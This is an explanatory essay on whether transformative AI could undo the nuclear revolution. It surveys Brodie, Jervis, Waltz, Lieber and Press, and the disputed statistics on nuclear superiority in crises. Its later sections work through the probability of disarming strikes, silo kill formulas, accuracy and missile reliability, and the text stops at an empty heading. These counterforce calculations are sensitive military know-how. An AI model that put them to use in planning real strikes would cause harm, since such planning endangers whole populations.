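# Could transformative AI undo the nuclear revolution and make military superiority matter again?

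## What is the nuclear revolution, and what would it mean to undo it?

The nuclear revolution is the thesis that a lead in weapons, troops or wealth loses most of its military value once two rival states can each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Its proponents argue that no such lead protects the stronger side's own cities. The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the core of the idea within months of Hiroshima, and the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis developed it into a general theory later in the Cold War. Most academic work on nuclear weapons still starts from it, including work by critics who doubt that the superpowers ever behaved as it implies.

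The nuclear revolution thesis now bears on how much power a lead in AI could give a state. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described nuclear deterrence as a key check on what a technologically dominant state can do to its rivals. Even a very large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power dictate to another while that check lasts, but if AI removed it, the leading state might have no rival able to match it.

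### Deterrence and the forces behind it

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the act would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to succeed. According to The New York Review of Books, the economist Jacob Viner was the first to call the atomic bomb a deterrent, in 1945, when only the United States had one. Viner expected the monopoly to end and reasoned that an attacker would then face retaliation on equal terms. Stephen Walt writes in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* that a state can protect its independence by threatening an aggressor with unacceptable damage, and no longer has to hold the border.

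A first strike is the opening nuclear attack. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already been attacked, and it is secure if no first strike could prevent it. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND in the late 1950s, criticised American planners for confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. One outdated bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles, so the size of a force before an attack was a poor guide to what it could do afterwards.

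Countervalue attacks hit cities and industry, while counterforce attacks hit the opponent's nuclear forces. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy so much of an arsenal that the victim cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. If it destroys the whole arsenal, strategists call it a "splendid first strike". Damage limitation has the more modest aim of reducing, but not eliminating, the harm a rival's nuclear forces could do. In this debate, superiority means an advantage in destroying the other side's forces or limiting damage to oneself, which does not have to mean having more warheads.

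States protect their nuclear weapons from attack in several ways. Missiles in silos, which are hardened underground launch tubes, cannot move. They depend on the strength of the silo, on the number of other silos an attacker must also hit, or on launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by hiding in the ocean for months at a time. Bombers can take off before an attack arrives. The United States has all three, known as its "triad", while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. Winter-Levy said the United States has none because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads.

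All these weapons depend on nuclear command and control: the sensors, command posts, people and communications that detect an attack and transmit launch orders. A missile that survives an attack in its silo cannot be used to retaliate if nobody can tell its crew to fire.

### How the argument runs

The argument begins with the technical claim that neither side can prevent the other from retaliating. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) drew this claim partly from the German flying bomb attacks of 1944. On 28 August, the best day of London's defence, the British brought down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and four reached the city. That was a very good result against ordinary explosives, but the defence would have failed if those four had been atomic bombs. Stopping most of an attack is therefore no longer enough when the weapons are nuclear.

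Retaliation also does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, a chapter of the same book, argued that a good chance of retaliation is enough, or even the attacker's belief that there is one. A state would therefore need to be confident that retaliation was unlikely before it attacked.

By 1989, when Jervis published *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, this condition was known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can inflict unacceptable damage even if the other strikes first. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a reassessment of the book thirty years later, Charles Glaser emphasizes Jervis's remark that "MAD is a fact, not a policy". Two states are in MAD whenever each has a secure second strike, whether or not they chose to be. Being in MAD does not commit them to bombing cities or firing all their weapons at once.

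The thesis also requires that a small part of an arsenal can do enough damage to deter an attack. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, estimated that one 300-kiloton weapon over Trafalgar Square on a working day would kill about 240,000 people instantly and cause 410,000 casualties. A state with only 100 weapons that lost half of them to a surprise attack could still do something like this fifty times. Glaser estimates that destroying somewhere from tens to a few hundred targets would essentially bring down a whole society. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. An attack that destroyed 98 per cent of such a force would leave about 200 warheads, which is about enough to do the damage Glaser describes.

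Brodie saw the consequence for arms competition before the Soviet Union had a bomb. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck either side's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000. Later readers sometimes drop his qualification that the number of bombs a victim owns affects how many will be left to retaliate with. Extra weapons can therefore be worth having as insurance, though they are worth much less as a way of gaining an advantage.

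None of this restrains leaders unless they understand it. Waltz thought they could hardly fail to, because nuclear peace rests on "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (cited in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina, 2026). Before a conventional war, leaders have to estimate the effects of morale, generalship, supply and luck, and they regularly get them wrong. A leader contemplating nuclear war needs to understand only that some cities will probably be destroyed.

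In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis explained why this rules out victory. A country can win a war in the strong sense of ending up better off than it began, or in the weaker sense of ending up better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Britain and France won the Second World War only in the weaker sense, since defeat by the Nazis would have been worse. Neither side could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. Such a war could also be over in days or even hours, so states might not have time to stop once they saw the damage, as they can in a slow war of attrition.

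Additional forces therefore make little difference. Waltz, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, called comparisons of strength "irrelevant" so long as neither side could be confident of disarming the other. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he also argued that arsenals could shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations, provided they stayed large enough for a second strike.

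Rivals still have disputes, but Winter-Levy described a shift in what settles them, from a balance of power to a "balance of nerves". Neither side can credibly threaten all-out war, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but either can take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody intends. The side that cares more about the issue should be willing to run more of that risk. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this reasoning to West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany that Western armies could not hold. His 1961 memo, which President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis, advised that any use of nuclear weapons should signal resolve and shared danger, and that destroying any particular target should be incidental.

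The 1961 Berlin crisis shows how the mechanism was supposed to work, but it is a poor test of the thesis because the Soviet Union was not yet the United States' nuclear equal. Austin Long, another contributor to Gavin's roundtable, reads Jervis as dating the start of a truly survivable Soviet second-strike capability to between 1962 and 1972.

### What the thesis predicts

Jervis listed what should follow if the theory is right: peace between the superpowers, few crises, reluctance on both sides to press an advantage to the limit, a status quo that is fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes that do not closely track either the nuclear or the conventional balance. Waltz made the strongest claim about war, writing in 1988 that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

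The theory also implies little arms racing. A state with a secure second strike has no reason to match a rival's larger arsenal, or to build counterforce weapons or missile defences, which cannot save it. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) therefore presented nuclear weapons as a way to have security at reasonable cost.

The nuclear revolution should also make states worry less about whether their rivals gain more than they do. Before nuclear weapons, a neighbour whose economy grew faster was a military threat even if both countries were getting richer, because it could use its wealth to build a winning army. If no army can win, the neighbour's faster growth is much less threatening. This prediction bears most directly on AI, because a government that believed it would have little military reason to fear coming second in an AI race, so long as its submarines and missiles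 stayed safe.

The evidence for the theory of the nuclear revolution is mixed. The great powers have not fought a major war with each other since 1945, and Jervis wrote in 1988 that there had been no severe superpower crisis for more than a quarter of a century, unless one stretched the term to include 1973. But nuclear states have kept building counterforce weapons and missile defences, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

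Proponents of the nuclear revolution theory did not expect all violence to stop. Jervis noted that the Soviet Union and China had skirmished on their border, and that Syria had nearly pushed nuclear-armed Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. According to what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, the safer two states feel from nuclear escalation, the freer they are to fight at lower levels. Glaser accepts this logic but, following Jervis, thinks people have taken it much too far. A conventional war between nuclear powers always carries some risk of nuclear escalation, and that risk is itself a substantial deterrent.

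Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons deserve the credit for the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued that they were "essentially irrelevant", because modern conventional war was already terrible enough to deter anyone. Jervis replied that in a conventional war at least one side can still hope to profit, and that quick victories such as Germany's in 1939–40 and Israel's in 1967 keep that hope alive. I think Jervis has the better argument, and most readers of both would probably agree. But if Mueller is right, a state that escaped nuclear retaliation might still find a great-power war not worth starting.

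### What AI would have to change

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by the size of these effects, so it doesn't require superintelligence, which roughly means a single machine that outdoes humans at everything. For nuclear strategy, the effect on research may matter more than any one application, since a country whose laboratories did decades of work in a few years could field weapons and sensors that its rivals had not begun to plan for.

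A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with an AI system in mind, but it applies equally to a state. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a lead is decisive depends on the situation. Technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. In the 1980s, for example, each superpower could destroy the other but not dominate it.

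Transformative AI could weaken Jervis's reasons for believing that MAD would last. Long quotes those reasons, which were that nuclear arms were not very expensive and that the American lead in technology was too small to keep the Soviet Union from developing the important systems itself. Both describe the American and Soviet economies of the 1980s. Glaser points out that Jervis was similarly imprecise when he said a shield over a whole society was impossible "in this century if not forever". The difference between a few decades and forever matters to a government deciding what to build. Glaser still thinks it fair to read the theory as holding that two rich and technically capable superpowers, each responding to the other, will preserve MAD. A rival that AI had left far behind might no longer have the technical capability to respond.

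"Undoing" the nuclear revolution can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The most literal way to undo the nuclear revolution is to remove a rival's second strike altogether. Lalwani sets out three ways to do this. The leading state could find and destroy the weapons before they are launched, including the submarines at sea and the launchers on the road. It could disable command and control so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches. These methods can work together, since a warhead has to survive the attack, receive its order and get past the interceptors before it does any harm. Success would bring back the world Brodie feared, in which a state could use the bomb without expecting much retaliation. It would not automatically let that state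 dominate others. Jervis and Mueller both note that the United States did not try to liberate Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, even though it had a nuclear monopoly.

A leading state might instead weaken its rival's second strike enough to shift the bargaining. Suppose it could cut the retaliation it faced from 200 warheads to 20 while keeping its own ability to destroy the rival completely. It would still lose perhaps twenty cities. But in a crisis the rival would have more to lose, might know it, and might give way sooner. American officials have reasoned along these lines. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would let the United States emerge from a nuclear war in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis thought officials who reasoned this way overlooked what a war would be for. Coming out less ruined than the enemy is no use if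 both sides regret having fought, so the bargaining advantage should be small while both remain highly vulnerable. The main disagreement is over how much vulnerability is too much, and there is no agreed threshold.

The remaining possibility is that the rival's nuclear weapons become irrelevant while staying intact. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. Winter-Levy described this as an upper bound on coercion, but a great deal of coercion is possible below it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute raises the possibility that superintelligence would increase industrial productivity and speed up invention so much that it transformed the international distribution of power. A rival could then lose its markets, allies and influence one at a time, with no single loss worth a nuclear war, even though its second strike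 remained secure and still protected it from invasion.

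## Did superiority ever stop mattering between nuclear powers?

By the mid-1960s neither superpower could hope to disarm the other. Even the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, prominent critics of the nuclear revolution thesis, accept this. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they explain that each side had too many weapons, on too many kinds of launcher, for the other to destroy them all with the inaccurate guidance systems of the time.

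According to the thesis, the competition should then have died down, but the two countries spent the next quarter of a century building more accurate missiles, hunting each other's submarines and working on missile defences. In 1980 President Carter, who had at first supported MAD, signed Presidential Directive 59, which moved American plans further from simple retaliation and towards fighting a nuclear war. If all this was sensible, the stalemate may have been weaker than it looked, but if it was a mistake, AI would have to break a stalemate that has held for sixty years.

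### Why the superpowers kept competing

In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis argued that American planners mistakenly went on treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones, and assumed that the side able to destroy more of the enemy's forces must be better off. He may well be right, but this explanation makes the thesis that superiority stopped mattering hard to test, since any behaviour that contradicts it can count as confusion. It also fits badly with Waltz's view that nuclear calculations are so easy that leaders could hardly get them wrong.

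Lieber and Press doubt that confusion could last so long. They complain that nuclear powers are "still competing as if they lived in a pre-nuclear world" (quoted in Craig and Amadae's 2021 critical review of their 2020 book, both titled *The myth of the nuclear revolution*). In the book, they explain this competition by arguing that a secure second strike is harder to build and easier to lose than the nuclear revolution thesis assumes.

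How hard a deterrent is to build depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter. Some theorists believe in existential deterrence, the idea that even a small and vulnerable arsenal is enough because part of it might survive an attack. Others think deterrence requires assured destruction, meaning a force that would certainly survive and could wreck the attacker's society. Lieber and Press tried to settle this by looking at how the United States behaved as the Soviet arsenal grew. By their dating, the Soviet Union had an existential deterrent in the early 1950s, could count on retaliating by 1962–64, and reached mutual assured destruction in 1965. If a few vulnerable weapons were enough, American plans should have changed in the early 1950s. Instead, the United States kept planning an overwhelming pre-emptive strike in case the Soviets threatened to attack, and accepted only in the 1960s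 that starting an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal.

Governments also seem reluctant to rely on small deterrents of their own. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, observes that many academic theorists think a small chance of retaliation will deter, while almost every nuclear-armed state has rejected that idea for its own forces. China was the exception for years, but it has since begun building an assured retaliatory force. This is good evidence of what governments want but weaker evidence of what deters their enemies, because a cautious government would buy extra weapons as insurance even if a few were enough to deter.

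Lieber and Press argue that a country can easily lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They say better accuracy, better sensors and much smaller arsenals have made disarming strikes feasible again in some rivalries, and their 2006 modelling suggested that even Russia's arsenal was vulnerable. They also say the United States is deliberately seeking "strategic primacy", meaning the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces with any combination of nuclear and conventional strikes, missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and cyber attack. On their account, the Cold War stalemate was real but depended on the technology of the time. They concede that many countries could make their forces much safer given enough time and motivation.

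Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) focuses more on what the competition could achieve in peacetime. In Green's account, the balance was delicate. American leaders could not be sure that MAD would last, or that allies and adversaries believed in it, and they thought the United States was better than the Soviet Union at turning new technology into weapons. Competing could therefore help the United States without a war, by keeping allies confident and Soviet leaders worried. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Austin Long found that Soviet officials late in the Cold War doubted that their retaliatory forces would stay secure, and feared that the Americans might pull ahead. Jervis's "fact" of MAD was evidently less obvious to them than to American theorists. But a frightened government may build more weapons instead of giving way.

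Craig and Amadae have two replies to the argument from behaviour. First, they say it equates military planners with the state. Throughout the Cold War, American officers drew up plans to win a nuclear war, but when war looked possible over Berlin and Cuba, political leaders made major concessions to avoid it, even though the United States was then massively superior. Second, they say a policy can last for decades without being rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years, and many people defended that on strategic grounds too. They add that the war-fighting strategy of the late 1970s was a political choice, not a response to any new Soviet weapon.

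The point about planners and presidents is strong because it concerns the moments when an advantage should have been most useful. In the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) likewise stress that Kennedy, the American leader whose judgement counted most in the Cuban crisis, saw no use in superiority when the danger was greatest. Still, the crisis is less one-sided than either pair suggests. Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba, as Kennedy had demanded, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Both those who believe in superiority and those who don't can therefore cite the outcome as evidence.

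### Do states with larger arsenals win more crises?

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two articles that counted cases in an attempt to move beyond such arguments. They seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a nuclear crisis is a contest of nerve that favours the superior side, because that side expects to suffer less in a war. Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, which involved 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents. Each pair appears twice, once for each state, making 52 entries. A state scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, compromise or stalemate. After controlling for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes, Kroenig found that superior states won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of Kroenig's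 2018 book, also uses 52 entries and reports that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by force, that another state change what it is doing. They found that such threats were no more likely to succeed when the state making them had nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing whatever is in dispute, and that using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that used them.

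Both results could be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, often in disputes with non-nuclear opponents. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. They also counted success differently. A state can win one of Kroenig's crises just by keeping what it already had, while a compellent threat succeeds only if the target gives something up. Ruiz and Preble think the whole case for superiority depends on blurring this distinction between deterring and compelling.

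Kroenig's result is also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* and found an error in how it handled paired entries. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union has by definition not won, so the 52 entries hold much less information than 52 separate cases would. Kroenig grouped the entries to account for this, but a mislabelled variable produced 17 groups instead of 26. The error affected the p-value, which is the chance of finding an association at least this strong if none really exists. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Correcting the labels raised it from 0.003 to 0.039, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 0.072. The estimated effect stayed the same size, but the evidence for it became much weaker.

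Several entries in the dataset are also questionable. Kroenig counted France as a nuclear power in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, although it had no arsenal until 1964. He also changed the standard coding of the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union from a stalemate to a Soviet victory, based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, even though Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island after the settlement. For India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, the estimates of the two arsenals overlap so much that nobody can say with confidence which side was superior.

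Higgins and colleagues proposed seven revisions of this kind and simulated the results if each had only some chance of being right. When that chance was about 5 per cent, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant, even at a looser threshold of 0.10. Without the India–Pakistan revision, the required chance rose to about 20 per cent, which is still low for revisions this plausible. A Stimson Center commentary on Kroenig's book similarly concluded, without using statistics, that arguments about superiority depend on a handful of crises in which leaders really took risks, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them.

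Even with better coding, no statistical method could reliably separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority, because the side with the larger arsenal almost always had the stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions were the American–Soviet disputes over Angola and Afghanistan. This problem matters less for AI than for nuclear theory, since a state with a large lead in AI would probably gain both advantages at once.

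States with an assured second strike did better in crises under most of the alternative codings and models that Higgins and colleagues tried, while superiority never reached the usual level of statistical significance. This is roughly what Jervis would have predicted, but the finding comes from the same few crises, and Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

A further difficulty for all these studies is that a crisis happens only if both sides let it. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), Fanlo and Sukin argue that a state with a vastly smaller arsenal will usually give in before a dispute becomes a crisis, unless giving in would threaten its survival. The lopsided crises that do occur are therefore the ones in which the weaker side is most determined and will keep raising the risk of war. They found that superiority is associated with victory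 when the arsenals are similar in size, but brings no advantage when they are very unequal. In *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), the Carnegie Endowment brought this research into the American debate about how to respond to China's nuclear build-up, and asked whether a larger arsenal might even be a disadvantage.

If Fanlo and Sukin are right, counting crises misses the cases in which superiority worked best, because the weaker state conceded quietly and no crisis followed. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions by neglecting this selection effect. If weaker states feared their rivals' arsenals, they should also start fewer crises. But Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, found that nuclear-armed states were no less likely to start a crisis against a superior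 opponent. This counts against the idea that superiority generally makes rivals cautious, but it doesn't rule out quiet concessions, because a state that yields to some demands can still start crises.

*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) notes that much of the qualitative research found no significant advantage in superiority, and that newer statistical work has produced conflicting results. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers the plausible explanation that nuclear crises follow different logics, so the results depend on which cases a researcher picks. Twenty crises are too few to divide by type and still measure the effect of superiority.

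The measure of superiority is also crude. In an online exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, Kroenig (2013) defined superiority as an advantage in the size of an arsenal, but a state can have the larger arsenal and still be unable to destroy much of the smaller one. AI might give a state the ability to find and destroy a rival's weapons, which a count of warheads doesn't measure.

### Is losing two cities instead of twenty an advantage?

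Damage limitation could help a state even if it remains vulnerable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two states in a crisis are each willing to run some risk of war to get their way. If V is the value of winning and C is the loss from war, the highest risk worth running is V/(V + C). The numbers that follow are invented, and the unit is the loss of one city.

Suppose the leading state would lose 20 cities in a war, and winning the dispute is worth a tenth of a city to it. It should accept a risk of war of up to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5 per cent. Its rival would lose 100 cities, but the dispute is near the rival's borders and winning is worth a whole city to it, so it should accept up to 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The rival will run the greater risk, so the leading state backs down. If better counterforce and missile defences cut the leading state's losses to two cities, its acceptable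 risk rises to 0.1/2.1, or nearly 5 per cent. The rival should then back down, even though it could still destroy two of the leading state's cities in retaliation.

This is essentially Kroenig's argument, and it assumes that losing two cities is a tenth as bad as losing twenty. Jervis and those who follow him doubt that leaders think this way. If losing two cities is already 80 per cent as bad as losing twenty, C falls only from 20 to 16, the acceptable risk rises to only 0.6 per cent, and the rival still wins. The leading state also has to trust its defences. Even if harm does rise in proportion to the number of cities lost, an even chance that the defences fail and it loses all twenty brings the acceptable risk back below 1 per cent. No American president has lost a city to a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how leaders would judge the harm as the number of lost cities grows, but the first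 few would probably weigh very heavily.

Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter applied the sceptical view to China in their 2016 article *Should the United States Reject MAD?* They concluded that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage a Chinese attack could do. They argued that the effort would add little to deterrence, make American intentions look more hostile, and increase the pressure on both sides to escalate in a crisis or a conventional war. Kroenig argues the opposite in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He thinks critics exaggerate the dangers, because a weaker state has no good reason to start a nuclear war in which it would suffer most, and he thinks the United States can afford the forces required.

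Lieber and Press give a reason to doubt that weaker states will be so restrained. Leaders who lose a conventional war to the United States typically face prison or death, so using a nuclear weapon to force a halt may look better to them than doing nothing. NATO planned to do the same when it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe. Lieber and Press take this as an argument for counterforce, since the United States may end up fighting a desperate nuclear-armed state anyway and should want to lose as few cities as possible if it does. This is a better argument for damage limitation than the bargaining argument, because it holds even if no rival ever backs down.

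But counterforce can also make nuclear war more likely, because a state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike may use them early. In the example above, cutting the losses from twenty cities to two leaves the leading state better off only if the chance of nuclear war rises less than tenfold. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, reaches a similar result with a formal model in which, unlike in Jervis's theory, the balance matters militarily. In the model, greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve a state's security only in narrow circumstances. Where they strengthen the incentive to strike first, or where the stalemate is already fragile, they may win better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Superiority could therefore bring concessions, as Kroenig argues, and still leave a state worse off overall, as Glaser and Fetter argue.

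North Korea is the closest thing to a present-day test. Its arsenal is small, and no other nuclear power is a likelier target for an American attempt at damage limitation. Yet D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, points out that the United States has not pressed its advantage there, and argues that sceptics of the nuclear revolution may be right about the technology but are less convincing about the politics. The test is imperfect because North Korean artillery can reach Seoul and a war might bring in China. Still, the case suggests that a leader who would probably lose only a few cities can be very cautious.

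### How much AI would have to add

If Jervis was right, AI changes little until it can almost completely eliminate a rival's second-strike capability. A government might still spend heavily on AI-guided counterforce for the same mistaken reasons Jervis saw in the Cold War, and frighten its rivals without making itself safer.

For Lieber and Press, AI would speed up an erosion that has already begun. They concede that threatened states can protect their forces given time, so much depends on whether AI lets the leading state improve its weapons faster than its rivals can adapt. In Green's account, the rival's expectations also matter. A government that expected to lose a technological race might start making concessions years before anyone could disarm it, or might hurry to build more weapons while it still could. Fanlo and Sukin's findings suggest that a widening lead would help the leading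 state most in disputes the weaker state can tolerate losing, and very little once the weaker state's survival is at stake.

If Kroenig is right, superiority has mattered all along, and a state doesn't have to cross a threshold to benefit from it. AI would only need to enlarge an advantage that the United States, for one, already has. Each further reduction in the damage it expected from a nuclear war would give it a little more leverage. The years after the Cold War are a problem for this view. The Soviet Union had collapsed, China was still a modest military power, and the American lead was larger than any in modern history. Yet Craig and Amadae argue that the United States could not turn that lead into primacy, because Russia and China could still retaliate, which made even serious coercion too dangerous.

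## How close to perfect must a disarming strike be?

The number of weapons that survive a disarming strike depends on how many targets the attacker must hit and how reliably it destroys each one.

Suppose an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each of N targets. On average, N(1 − p) targets survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is p^N, because all N attempts must succeed. A strike on 400 targets with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one leaves four survivors on average, and has only a 1.8 per cent chance of leaving none. For even odds of leaving none, the attacker needs p to be about 99.83 per cent.

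| Number of targets | Chance that none survives if p = 95% | If p = 99% | If p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | almost zero | 1.8% | 67% |

An attacker that can tolerate some retaliation doesn't need to do this well. In the example with 400 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that four or fewer survive is about 63 per cent. Kroenig would count that as a large gain in bargaining power, while Jervis would say the two sides still deter each other. Whether a leader would gamble on such odds is a political question. The targets also differ in importance, since one missile can carry several warheads and one submarine carries many missiles.

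A missile defence further lowers the standard the strike must meet. If 20 warheads survive the strike and the defence stops each with a probability of 90 per cent, two get through on average, and the chance that none does is 12 per cent. The same defence would be much more useful after a better strike. Suppose each of the 400 targets is a missile with one warhead, and the strike destroys each with a probability of 99 per cent. On average, 0.4 warheads then get through the defence, which raises the chance that none does from 1.8 to 67 per cent. With four warheads on each missile, that chance is only about 25 per cent.

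### When failures have a common cause

These figures apply only if the attacker's failures are independent, but many real failures have a common cause. Suppose the strike on 400 targets has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a 10 per cent chance of being undermined by a hidden flaw that lets 40 survive. The average is still four survivors, but if the failures were independent, the chance of leaving none would be only 1.8 per cent, and the strike would almost never leave 40. Correlated failures therefore make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely.

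Correlated failures also limit what an attacker can gain by firing more warheads. If two warheads each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo and their failures are independent, together they have a 99 per cent chance. But if a shared fault would disable all warheads of the same kind 5 per cent of the time, firing more of them cannot raise the chance above 95 per cent.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) identified several such faults. An attacker that misjudges the position of one silo will probably misjudge its neighbours in the same way. Errors in the attacker's model of the Earth's gravity affect all the missiles it launches from the same area, and winds over a missile field push all the arriving warheads in the same direction. A design flaw can affect every warhead of a type. The first three tests of a new warhead for the American Minuteman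 III missile produced much weaker explosions than its designers had predicted, and they had to change the design.

Testing can reveal some of these flaws, but establishing a success rate as high as 99 per cent would take hundreds of trials. Bunn and Tsipis reported that the United States typically flew a new long-range missile 25 to 30 times when it entered service, and five to ten times a year after that. Even 30 flawless flights would show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the missile works at least 90 per cent of the time. Showing 99 per cent would take about 300 flawless flights, and 99.83 per cent more than 1,700. Firing several warheads at each target reduces the reliability each one needs, but the attacker then has to trust that the warheads' failures are independent, and no country can test that assumption by rehearsing a strike on hundreds of real silos.

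### Accuracy and the vulnerability of silos

A warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends on its accuracy, its explosive yield, the hardness of the silo and the reliability of the missile. Yield and hardness determine the lethal radius, R, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads land. For a missile that works, the standard formula for the chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

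In 1983 the Soviet SS-19 missile had an estimated CEP of 250 metres, and its warheads could destroy an American silo from about 300 metres. The formula gives each warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo if the missile works. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that the missiles would work 75 per cent of the time, which lowers the chance to 47 per cent for one warhead and 72 per cent for two. Halving the CEP would have raised the chance for a working missile from 63 to 98 per cent, so almost all the remaining failures would have been missiles that didn't work. Accuracy matters more than yield because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Press notes that a warhead that lands twice as close is just as effective with one-eighth of the yield.

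Lieber and Press (2017) used the same kind of calculation in *The New Era of Counterforce* to show how much American missiles had improved. In 1985 a warhead on a land-based Minuteman III had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had a 74 per cent chance. For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent with the larger of their two warheads. Their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 per cent instead of 80. The difference probably comes from reliability. The article's basic calculation assumes that 80 per cent of missiles work, but Lieber and Press think more than 90 per cent of modern missiles do.

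Better accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which one incoming warhead destroys or deflects another. A warhead that explodes near a silo without destroying it throws up dust that can protect the silo from later warheads, so planners gained little by sending more than two to each silo. Once nearly every working warhead hits, most of the remaining failures are missiles that break down in flight. These raise no dust at the target, so sending a third warhead becomes worthwhile.

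Lieber and Press combined these changes in a model of an attack on 200 silos, roughly the number Russia had at the time. In 1985, two Minuteman warheads per silo would have left 42 intact. Modern submarine warheads with 90 per cent reliability would be expected to leave none if the attacker sent three to each silo or could quickly replace missiles that failed during launch.

That "none" is a rounded average. If three warheads each have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo and fail independently, the silo has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving. Across 200 silos, the average is 0.2 survivors, and there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. The attack would also need 600 warheads, and in 2016 the United States reportedly had only 384 of the larger submarine warheads. It would have had to use some of its 768 smaller ones, which Lieber and Press consider effective against silos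 only because of an improved fuze.

### How far to trust the silo calculations

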